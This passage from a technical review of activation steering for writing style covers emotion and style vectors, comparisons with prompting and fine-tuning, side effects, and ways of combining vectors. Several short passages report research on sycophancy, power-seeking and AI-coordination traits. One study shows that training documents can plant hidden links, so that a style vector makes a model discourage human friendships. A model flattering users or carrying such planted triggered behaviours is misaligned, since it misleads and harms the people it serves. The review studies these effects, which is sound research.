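The ratings at λ = 0.35 overstate what steering can achieve in usable text, because the strongest emotions appeared in text that had already deteriorated. Comprehensibility held up to a strength of about 0.15 and then fell. The variety of words fell too, which is a sign of repetition. The threshold of 0.15 applies only to this set-up. Konen and colleagues steered three layers instead of all of them, and some of their answers were still readable at strengths ten times as high.

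The correlations between readers' ratings and the classifier's average 0.776. This figure measures agreement about the intensity of the target emotion, though the paper's abstract presents it as agreement about quality. Each correlation uses only eight pairs of averages, one for each strength. If both sets of ratings rise with λ, the correlation is high even when readers and the classifier disagree about individual texts. Human and automatic scores for comprehensibility began to fall at about the same strength, but the automatic scores came from the model that had written the texts.

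The classifier's scores for the anger vector were misleading. As steering strength increased, the score for anger rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while the score for disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. A researcher who saw only these scores might have concluded that the vector was really for disgust. Readers also noticed more disgust, but they gave clearly higher ratings for anger too. They could rate each emotion separately, while the classifier had to divide a total probability of 1 among all of them.

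Individual readers were not very consistent. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of one person's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging ten people's ratings raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. A study with only one or two readers per text could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Thirty-six writing preferences

Emotions change the vocabulary of a text, but many writing styles also involve its structure. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 preferences, from punctuation habits to whole genres, in one Qwen model and one Llama model. For the first test they used the kind of short question on which they had built and tuned the vectors, so the results show steering at its best. These traits ranked among the ten best or the ten worst in both models:

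| Among the ten best | Among the ten worst |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Third-person perspective |
| Informal tone | Questions and answers |
| Rhetorical questions | Conditional expressions |
| Capitals for emphasis | Tweet style |

How well some traits could be steered depended on the model. Steering for emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. When steering failed, Qwen's text more often became incoherent, while Llama's more often showed no sign of the trait.

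The ranking uses the final score of the steered text, not the gain over unsteered text. Formal tone and step-by-step structure may therefore score high partly because the models tend to write that way without steering.

Subbiah and colleagues also used the same vectors to steer 125 summaries and 100 emails. The source texts included news stories, film reviews and scientific papers. Many traits were weaker, especially in summaries, which the researchers suggest are too impersonal for much style. Second-person narration and the use of headings and subheadings transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the worst-performing traits on short questions, improved considerably, perhaps because a summary is already short.

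Part of the apparent loss may come from a change of judge. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, but GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. If GPT-4o scores a trait more strictly, the trait's score will fall even if the vector works equally well. Scoring both kinds of text with both judges would show how much of the loss comes from the change of judge.

### Do traits that run through the whole text steer best?

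According to Subbiah and colleagues, the traits that are easiest to steer match how the models usually write and affect the text as a whole. Rhyme, by contrast, is unusual and matters mostly at the ends of lines. The researchers did not measure how much of a text each trait affects, but their ranking allows a rough check.

Six of the twelve traits fit the explanation that styles running through the whole answer are easier to steer than local ones, and six contradict it, though the sorting is debatable for some traits. Among those that fit, formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure run through the whole answer and worked well, while rhyme and conditional expressions are more local and worked badly. Among those that contradict it, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis were among the best, although they affect only a few sentences or words. Screenplay format,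 tweet style, third-person perspective and a question-and-answer structure affect nearly every line, and they were among the worst.

Another possible explanation is that steering adds the same vector at every token, which can make one kind of word or mark more likely throughout, such as capitals, question marks or bullets. This may be badly suited to styles that require different things at different points in the text. In rhyme, the end of one line has to match the end of another. A screenplay alternates between scene headings, names and speech, and a dialogue between questions and answers. This would explain why steering works for capitals and not for rhyme, but it doesn't explain why steering fails for third-person perspective.

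Tran and colleagues offer some indirect support for the original idea. They steered a model towards a Reddit user's style with vectors, each for one aspect of writing, and measured similarity to the user's writing with Wegmann and colleagues' style embedding. Figurative language scored 0.463, tone 0.427, perspective 0.403 and structure 0.399. More local aspects scored lower, with 0.333 for syntax, 0.310 for vocabulary and 0.103 for surface features.

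However, these scores measure how close the text came to the user's style, not whether the intended aspect changed. The vectors were built from rewrites in which a model tried to reverse one aspect of the user's text at a time. GPT-4.1 checked these rewrites and found that tone was the aspect that changed most in 93.5% of those meant to change tone, but structure changed most in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. The "structure" vector therefore probably contains much tone and vocabulary as well.

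A researcher could test the explanation properly by asking a model to write in each style, measuring the share of sentences that show the style, and checking whether that share predicts the gain from steering.

### Fifty behaviours and the cost to relevance

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, most of which go beyond style. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it to Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15. To test prompting, they gave the same model and a GPT-4 model a prompt that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the average trait scores for Llama.

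| Behaviours | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In one study, steering gave mixed results for style and format. It reliably produced double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

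Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's disposition but cannot supply knowledge. This is plausible for public figures, because a prompt that names Marie Curie cues everything the model has learned about her, while a vector for "Marie Curie" may convey only that the speaker is a scientist. The conclusion also fits the distinction between style and content, since an impersonation needs facts as well as a manner.

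They also report that steering severely damaged the answers. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 for the prompted models.

These averages do not represent well-tuned steering. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that relevance and coherence approached zero at the high end. They say the averages cover all trials, and they give no rule for choosing a strength for each behaviour. If the averages include every strength, they include many settings that nobody would use. For example, if coherence were 90 at the five lowest strengths and 35 at the other fifteen, the average would be 48.75. That is close to the reported figure, although a researcher could get 90 by choosing a low strength.

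The trait scores probably do not come from the same pool of answers. For most behaviours, strong steering also lowered the trait score, so an average of 90.8 over all strengths would be surprising. The paper's results are also inconsistent about which behaviours are easiest to steer. Character types and format cues had the highest peaks in the search over strengths, but personality traits ranked highest in the comparison with prompting.

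In a fair test, researchers would choose the strength for each behaviour on a separate set of questions, require a minimum coherence score, and then report all three scores for the same answers. Even then, relevance might fall for some behaviours. A model that acts as a vegan advocate brings up animals when the question is about something else, and a judge can reasonably call that a digression.

### From English to Finnish

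If a vector captures a style rather than particular words, it should also work in another language. Leino and Karlgren (2025), in *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, tested this with Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on English and Finnish. They had another model, Mistral Large 2, rewrite 157 snippets of conversation from English podcasts in two styles, formal and exaggeratedly jolly. From these English texts they built a conversational vector and a jolly vector.

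Poro then answered 100 questions in each language with and without steering. Mistral Large 2 also judged which of the two answers fitted the style better. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its choice changed.

| Style | Language | Steered answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolly | English | 98% | 1% |
| Jolly | Finnish | 96% | 3% |
| Conversational | English | 92% | 7% |
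| Conversational | Finnish | 83% | 12% |

The jolly style transferred almost perfectly, but it had an advantage because the sample answers in both languages are full of emojis, which do not depend on language. The conversational style is a harder test because its typical words differ between English and Finnish. It still won 83% of the comparisons, but it sometimes made the Finnish less fluent.

A win shows only that the judge preferred the steered answer, not by how much or why. In one case the whole Finnish answer to a question about ugly ducklings was "Heistä tulee joutsenia!" ("They become swans!"). The judge counted it as conversational, but it may have won just because it was short. The model used as the judge had also written the jolly examples, so it may have favoured answers that matched its own version of the style. Three students checked ten of the judge's decisions. They agreed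 closely with one another about the jolly style (0.922, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less about the conversational one (0.610).

The conversational vector also shows how the choice of texts can affect steering. To find informal passages, Leino and Karlgren searched the podcasts for words such as "gonna", "yeah" and "dude". When they raised the strength from 0.05 to 0.07, the vector pushed the model towards one of these words, and one English answer repeated "you're gonna" endlessly.

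### Predicting which vectors will work

Many vectors fail, so it would help to identify the bad ones before generating any text. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in the contrast set that a vector would fail. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and opinions. They used 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it.

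On average, steering made the target answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the contrast set predicted both a larger effect and fewer reversals. One is agreement among the pairs:

agreement = average of cos(δᵢ, v)

Here δᵢ is the difference in activations within pair i, and v is the average of these differences. If all the differences point in the same direction, the agreement is 1. If the agreement is close to 0, the differences do not share a direction, and their average describes none of them well.

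The other is the separation of the two groups along the line through their means:

d′ = (distance between the means) / (typical standard deviation within a group)

Suppose the means lie at 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and if the activations follow a bell curve, only about 2% of them fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% fall on the wrong side. The groups then overlap so much that the direction of v describes many examples poorly.

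Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same examples with seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt clearly worked better than the rest. Success depended mainly on the dataset, which suggests that some behaviours have a more consistent direction in the model than others.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, but the two results can both be right. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, which is practically zero. They describe their measure of separation as the raw gap between the positive and negative examples, without dividing it by the scatter. Two groups can have a large gap and still overlap if both are widely scattered. They also describe the gap as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another. And they compared it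 with the final trait score, while Braun and colleagues measured the change that steering caused.

A larger contrast set also helps. With more examples, Bas and Novak could steer towards a vegan persona more strongly before the quality collapsed. Leino and Karlgren built one vector for switching from English to Finnish using a single pair of translations about printers. When asked why veins look blue, the steered model answered in fluent Finnish, but about the ink in inkjet printers.

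These predictors have two limitations for style. Braun and colleagues tested one model on multiple-choice questions, and Gao and colleagues found that success on such questions does not always carry over to free text. More importantly, a confound, such as a consistent difference in length, can produce high agreement between pairs and clear separation between groups. A good score therefore suggests that the vector will have a consistent effect, but not necessarily the intended one.

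### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

For most users the obvious alternative is to ask for the style. The largest comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. An LLM judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

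score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a 0 on any of the three gets 0. A method therefore cannot make up for producing nonsense by showing the concept strongly.

Wu and colleagues tuned the strengths more carefully than Bas and Novak did. For each concept and method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half. The table gives averages over both models and all layers. The last column gives each method's AUC for detecting the concept in a text.

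| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with an adapter) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to steer and detect) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting and fine-tuning worked much better than ordinary steering vectors. Prompting's lead was greater in the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 in the smaller one. The probe's weights were among the worst for steering towards concepts, although they were nearly the best for detecting them. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914, so most of the concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

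AxBench puts the difference of means at a disadvantage, though, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote the texts without it, in answer to other questions. The subtraction therefore also picks up differences in how the two models write and between the two sets of questions. Prompting does not use these texts, and the fine-tuning methods use only those with the concept. Vectors computed from matched pairs of texts might do better.

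In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later used labelled examples to select and name the features of sparse autoencoders. This brought the method close to the LoRA result, though LoRA was itself well behind prompting.

The benchmark is also mostly about content. Wu and colleagues took its concepts from lists of sparse-autoencoder features, and they give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) illustrates AxBench's prompting method with an instruction to mention programming constructs and data structures, followed by a question about how to make a cake. Such a request is easy to put into words, so success with it is weak evidence about formality, and weaker still about the habits of an individual writer.

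Results on style itself are mixed. In Konen and colleagues' tests, prompts worked better than vectors for emotions but hardly changed sentiment. In Popp and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning clearly beat steering at imitating writers of scientific abstracts. In Tran and colleagues' study, steering did better than TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate writers from a few examples. Human readers compared rewritten Reddit posts and preferred the steered version in 114 of the 185 judgments that were not ties (61.6%), and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred it 71.2% of the time on a larger set. Readers may also have disliked the padding in TinyStyler's posts, which were on average 4.4 times as long as the originals.

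### Graded control and styles that are hard to describe

Diallo and colleagues claim that steering has two advantages over prompting: a single number sets the intensity of the style, and a vector can reproduce a style that is hard to put into words. Defenders of steering argue that such advantages matter more than a high score on a yes-or-no task.

Their experiment only partly supports the first claim. Readers' ratings rose with λ for five emotions, but the experiment did not compare the vectors with prompts such as "slightly sad" and "very sad", and only strengths up to about 0.15 left the text intact.

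*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) directly compares prompting with steering. The prompts asked for a style by number, for example a formality of 2 out of 7. For steering, the researchers converted the seven levels into coefficients from −10 to 10, with 0 in the middle. An LLM judge rated the intensity of each style on the same seven-point scale. The ratings rose more steeply with the coefficient than with the number in the prompt on at least 29 of 35 dimensions.

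This is good evidence that models interpret numbers in a prompt loosely, whichever part of the model the coefficient acts on. But a steep slope doesn't establish fine control, because the slope depends on the range of coefficients, and a style that jumps from absent to extreme at one level can also produce one. It would be more useful to know how often the judge's rating matched the requested level.

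Tran and colleagues provide the most direct test of the second claim because they compare two ways of using the same aspects of a writer's style, such as tone and perspective. One method described these aspects in the prompt, and the other turned them into steering vectors. The table shows how similar each method's output is to the writer's style, measured with Wegmann and colleagues' style embedding.

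| Texts | Model | Aspects in the prompt | Aspects as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.558 | 0.676 |
| Reddit posts | Qwen3-4B | 0.478 | 0.678 |
| Tweets | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.634 | 0.763 |
| Tweets | Qwen3-4B | 0.415 | 0.756 |
| Long texts | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.638 | 0.640 |
| Long texts | Qwen3-4B | 0.601 | 0.715 |

Steering did much better than prompting in every case but one. This advantage cannot be due to length, because longer texts usually give an embedding more style to match, and the prompted rewrites were much longer. On the Reddit posts, they were 14 and 17 times as long as the originals, while the steered rewrites were 0.88 and 1.26 times as long. The advantage cannot be due to copying either, since the steered posts shared fewer words with the writer's sample.

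The size of the advantage is less certain. On the LUAR measure, steering beat prompting by only 0.002 on Reddit posts with Llama and 0.012 with Qwen. On tweets with Llama, steering also changed the meaning more, with a similarity to the original of 0.551 against 0.678 for prompting. Tran and colleagues searched for the best steering strength for each text but did not tune the prompt similarly. A rewrite 17 times as long as its source suggests that the prompt was poor, and an instruction to keep the original length might have made the comparison much closer.

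## Side effects and combinations of steering vectors

Asking a model to be concise usually makes its reply shorter, but also tends to make it seem less expert. Unrequested changes like this drop in apparent expertise are called *side effects*. Both prompts and steering vectors cause them.

### Side effects of style prompts

Cho and colleagues chose twelve styles by surveying 127 papers on conversational agents. They prompted for one style at a time and had Qwen3-8B judge whether the styled reply or a neutral one was more expert, more polite and so on for all twelve features, which gives 144 win rates. A win rate of 50% means the prompt had no effect on the feature. The twelve styles also changed the length of replies.

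Replies to prompts that asked for concision won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Prompts that asked for efficiency also shortened the replies, but these replies won more often, at 37.8% on expertise and 33.8% on helpfulness. Asking for concision may have an effect beyond length, or it may have shortened the replies more.

Some effects were asymmetric. Prompting for an expert reply made the reply seem more efficient (66.0%), but prompting for an efficient reply made it seem less expert.

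Prompts caused all these side effects. Cho and colleagues used steering only afterwards, to counteract them. They picked five pairs of features in which prompting for one had clearly suppressed the other, kept the prompt, and added a steering vector for the suppressed feature. The table gives win rates against neutral replies. The first three pairs are from a Llama 3 model and the last two are from Qwen3-8B.

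| Requested style / suppressed feature | Requested style: prompt only | Requested style: with vector | Suppressed feature: prompt only | Suppressed feature: with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81.2% | 36.7% | 28.1% | 66.0% |
| Efficient / helpful | 53.2% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 94.1% |
| Curious / empathetic | 82.2% | 94.0% | 43.8% | 82.0% |
| Engaging / impartial | 98.2% | 94.8% | 30.4% | 47.4% |
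| Polite / efficient | 69.7% | 95.9% | 44.0% | 45.9% |

The vector raised the suppressed feature above 50% in three of the five pairs, but in two of those three it also undid the requested style. With the expertise vector, replies to a prompt for concision seemed less concise than neutral replies. Prompting for both features did better than the vector on the suppressed feature in all five pairs, and on the requested style in four.

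A better vector at a lower strength might have kept more of both styles. Cho and colleagues chose the layer only by its effect on the suppressed feature, so the search did not check whether the requested style survived. They added each vector at full length without trying smaller strengths. They also built the vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which, according to their algorithm, choice A was always the styled reply, so the difference between the letters A and B did not average out.

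### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering vectors affect features other than the ones they target in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). Their list of 67 behaviours includes style features such as humour, analogies and punchiness, and others such as refusing borderline requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

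For each behaviour, the researchers wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one calling for the behaviour and one suppressing it, and took the difference in mean activations at the last prompt token. They counted a vector as valid only if it changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. Behaviours without a valid vector stayed in the study as possible side effects.

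The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour i and a column for each measured behaviour j. They estimated each entry as follows:

1. Find the widest range of steering strengths at which the text does not degenerate, and pick five evenly spaced strengths λ in it.
2. At each strength, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts come from six settings, such as coding, creative writing and emotional support, so that every behaviour has an occasion to appear.
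3. Have a judge, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer for every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the 20 scores s for behaviour j. Its slope is

   slope = Σ (λ − λ̄) s / Σ (λ − λ̄)²

   where λ̄ is the average strength.
5. Average the slopes over the prompts to get the entry Mᵢⱼ, and multiply by the width wᵢ of the range of strengths to get the total change in score:

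   Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ Mᵢⱼ

Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average score for analogies rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is 10 and the width is 0.04, and multiplying them gives the total change of 0.4 points. The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

With more than 3,000 entries per model, an ordinary 5% threshold would produce over 150 false alarms by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore used a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported side effects below 5%. Between 33% and 50% of the entries passed, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for clear policy explanations raised initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, though that check covered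 six entries.

The scores come from a model judge, and people may disagree with it. A second judge from another model family ranked answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four, including empathy and analogies, passed the agreement threshold set in advance.

### Elaboration against terseness

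The side effects follow a simple pattern. A single product accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix:

Δᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ measures how strongly vector i makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ measures how much behaviour j increases with elaboration. Examples, initiative and step-by-step teaching have a positive b, while punchiness and minimal answers have a negative one. In Gemma-3-4B, the initiative vector raised the use of examples by 0.91 points, and the vector for minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. These side effects of steering resemble the earlier result that concise replies seemed less expert.

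The pattern describes the large effects better than the small ones. It accounts for less than half of the strength of roughly half of the significant side effects.

Is elaboration just another word for length? Ong and colleagues tested this by predicting each side effect from length alone:

predicted effect = (change in length from vector i) × (change in score j per unit of length)

They estimated the second factor from unsteered answers. The prediction explained 11%, 17% and 19% of the variance in the three models. They also subtracted from every score the part that length predicts in unsteered text. This made the main pattern more dominant, so the judge was evidently not just rewarding long answers.

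Length still matters more than the 19% suggests. The correlation between a vector's value of a and its effect on length was at least 0.93 in every model. Vectors seem to lengthen answers by adding examples and explanations, which affect the judge more than the word count does.

The contrast sets may have put this pattern into the vectors. Prompts that call for initiative, analogies or careful teaching also call for longer answers than prompts that suppress them. Stolfo and colleagues made working length vectors from activations at the last prompt token, so those activations evidently carry information about the length of the coming answer. If most of the 67 contrast sets differ in expected length, most of the vectors share a component for elaboration, and steering with any of them would produce the same side effects. Rebuilding the vectors from prompts balanced for expected length would show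 how much of the 64% remains.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

Side effects of steering are often asymmetric, but they are commonly predicted from the cosine similarity between vectors, which is symmetric. For example, if the vectors for formality and politeness have a high cosine similarity, steering towards either one is expected to increase the other. Ong and colleagues looked at pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other. In 18 to 26% of them, the two effects had opposite signs, which no symmetric measure can predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

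The asymmetry is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction that detects it. Let v be the steering vector for a behaviour and r the vector that reads its strength from the activations. Take two behaviours A and B:

- v(A) = (1, 0) and r(A) = (1, −2)
- v(B) = (1, 1) and r(B) = (1, 0)

Each steering vector raises the behaviour it targets by 1. Steering towards A also raises B by r(B) · v(A) = 1, but steering towards B lowers A by 1, because r(A) · v(B) = 1 − 2 = −1. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0.71 in both cases.

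On behaviours left out of the fit, the ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several variants, which first rescales the activations so that their coordinates vary equally and independently, explained 23%. The rescaling helped on the Gemma models but not on Qwen, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects to know which variant to use.

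A steering vector's cosine with the refusal vector did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. One safety check relies on such a correlation, assuming that a vector nearly perpendicular to the refusal vector will leave refusals unchanged.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by treating the steered and the measured behaviour differently, as in the example above. They needed only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with the activations at two layers and the judge's scores:

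1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
2. Train a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steering layer.
3. Forecast the side effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j as

   forecast = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

The matrix estimates how steering changes the activations at the later layer, and the probe is applied to that change. The forecast depends on which of the two behaviours is steered and which is measured. The method also works when the measured behaviour has no working steering vector, since it needs only a probe for that behaviour.

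For a new vector, the forecast ranking of side effects had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the ordinary cosine. Even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.83 to 0.91, because the measured effects are noisy. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes could not reliably recognise.

The forecasts are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the predicted sign was right in 68%, 78% and 71% of them. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50 to 58%.

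Cosine similarity did nearly as well on this last test. It predicted the sign correctly in 66%, 75% and 67% of the cases it flagged itself, and the difference from the probe method could be due to chance. Very similar vectors probably tend to move behaviours together, even though cosine similarity is not very informative about the many pairs in between. The main advantages of the probes are better ranking and wider coverage.

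The flagged tenth of behaviours also contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects. The behaviours that had changed most under other vectors were a better guide to which would change most under a new one, since some behaviours respond to almost any steering. A researcher without such measurements can use the forecast to decide what to check first, but unflagged behaviours can also change substantially.

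### A badly isolated vector or a real link

When a concision vector makes replies less expert, the cause may be the contrast set, if its concise texts were also less expert. The model may instead link the two styles, so that anything that makes it concise also makes it less expert. Or the cause may be the brevity itself, since a short reply has less room to show knowledge and readers or judges may mark it down for that.

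Cho and colleagues found side effects from prompts, which have no contrast set, so a badly isolated vector cannot be the cause. When prompts and steering produce the same side effect, that is some evidence that the intended change and the side effect are linked in the model or the text.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found signs that warmth and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were poorly isolated from each other. They built a contrast set for warmth, used existing test questions for sycophancy, and plotted the activations along the two vectors. The region for warm but not sycophantic text was almost empty. They suspect that some of the texts carried both traits, although each set was meant to vary only one. However, the plot would look the same if each set did vary only one trait and the model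 represented the two together.

*Behavioral Couplings* shows that steering a model towards a style can also produce a behaviour linked to that style in training, at least when the researchers created the link themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science in the playful manner of a rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. Training alone produced neither behaviour. Steering the trained model towards the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers, but the same kind of steering had no such effect on a model not trained on the documents. For two other characters, steering produced the linked behaviour in up to 60% and 90% of answers.

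These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and they are probably based on ten answers per setting, since all the rates are multiples of 10%. But the comparison with an untrained model shows that the documents created the link, so the side effect was not merely an accident of the contrast set. Links could also form chains. When a second set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, later fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone made the model recommend whisky, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky.

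A similar test for concision and expertise could start with a contrast set that crosses the two features. Writers would produce each text in four versions: concise and expert, concise and inexpert, wordy and expert, wordy and inexpert. The concision vector is then

v = ½ [(concise expert − wordy expert) + (concise inexpert − wordy inexpert)]

where each term is a mean activation. Both sides have the same level of expertise, so expertise cancels as far as the writers succeeded.

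If steering with this vector leaves expertise unchanged, the original vector was poorly isolated. If expertise still falls, researchers can ask readers to rate the expertise of the writers' own texts. If readers rate the concise expert versions below the wordy ones, the link between concision and lower perceived expertise comes at least partly from the texts or the readers, and no vector can remove it. Otherwise, the link probably comes from the model. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on concise expert writing and another on ordinary text, then steering both with the same vector. If expertise falls less in the first copy, the link depends on what the model has learned.

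### Adding vectors together

Users often want several styles at once, such as a formal tone with short sentences. The simplest method is to add the vectors:

h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

*ORBIT* describes two ways that adding steering vectors together can fail. The vectors can cancel each other, or one can dominate. Suppose two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.87. Adding both moves the activation 1.87 units along each, nearly twice the intended distance. Adding the first and subtracting the second moves it only 0.13 units along the first.

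In Ogasawara and colleagues' example, unsteered replies scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering away from sycophancy lowered sycophancy to 46.0 and warmth to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector as well raised warmth only to 30.0 and raised sycophancy to 51.5.

Their remedy describes the activation by coordinates along the steering vectors:

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + rest

Solving for z₁ and z₂ accounts for the overlap between the vectors. The method then sets both coordinates to the desired values instead of adding a fixed amount. This raised warmth to 43.0, which is higher than with the plain sum but lower than without steering, while sycophancy stayed at 51.5.

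It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from handling the overlap. A version that adds to the coordinates instead of setting them scored 42.0 for warmth. But adding an amount to z₁ is algebraically the same as adding that amount of v₁, so at equal strengths this version is the plain sum. Its advantage over the plain sum presumably comes from different strengths.

Tests on other traits in Llama 2, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, give stronger support. For closely related traits, the researchers measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of the other. The average spread fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with the coordinate method, so the method reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

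### Two to four writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues, after tuning their vectors for writing preferences one at a time, compared four ways of combining them:

- **Orthogonalised sum.** They project the first vector out of the second, just as a researcher can project out length, then add both vectors at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers.** Each vector goes in at its own tuned layer, or one layer apart if the tuned layers are the same.
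- **Tuned mean.** They average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- **Unit-length mean.** They scale every vector to length 1, average them and multiply the result by one shared strength.

The table shows results for two vectors on the short questions used for tuning. Trait expression is the average for the two styles, and both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
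|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method of combining the vectors reduced style expression by 16 to 40 points compared with using the same vectors alone. Only the unit-length mean kept coherence above 75, the minimum the researchers had used when tuning single vectors.

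The table is a weak test of orthogonalising because its first three rows share some runs. Each vector had a tuned layer of 16 or 20, and when the two layers differed, the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean were the same as the different-layers method.

The unit-length mean also steers the model more weakly, which must account for some of its coherence. Its shared strength was about twice the average length of a vector, but averaging two vectors halves each one's share, so each acts at a strength of about 1. The researchers had tuned the single vectors over strengths from 1 to 5.

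For summaries and emails, Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four vectors. As they added vectors, trait expression fell with every method, and with four, most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. Coherence rose with the unit-length mean, probably because its push kept shrinking. With four vectors, each acts at a strength of only about 0.5. The unit-length mean at layer 20 gave the best balance for Qwen, and the tuned mean did for Llama. The researchers suggest raising the shared strength as the number of styles grows, which means tuning it again for every combination.

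An average over styles can also hide an imbalance. The 56.4 for Qwen at layer 20 is the average of 63.0 for one style and 49.7 for the other. *ORBIT* therefore reports the share of targeted attributes that improve and a score that is positive only when all of them improve.

### Why perpendicular vectors can still interfere

Orthogonalising makes vectors perpendicular at the layer where they are added. The later layers then process the sum, and they are nonlinear. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation tracks formality and the second tracks humour, with steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A neuron in a later layer computes

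n = max(0, formality + humour − 1)

and the layer subtracts n from the humour coordinate. Such a neuron might reflect the fact that formal texts seldom contain jokes. Starting from (0, 0), the results are:

| Vectors added | n | Activation after the later layer |
|---|---|---|
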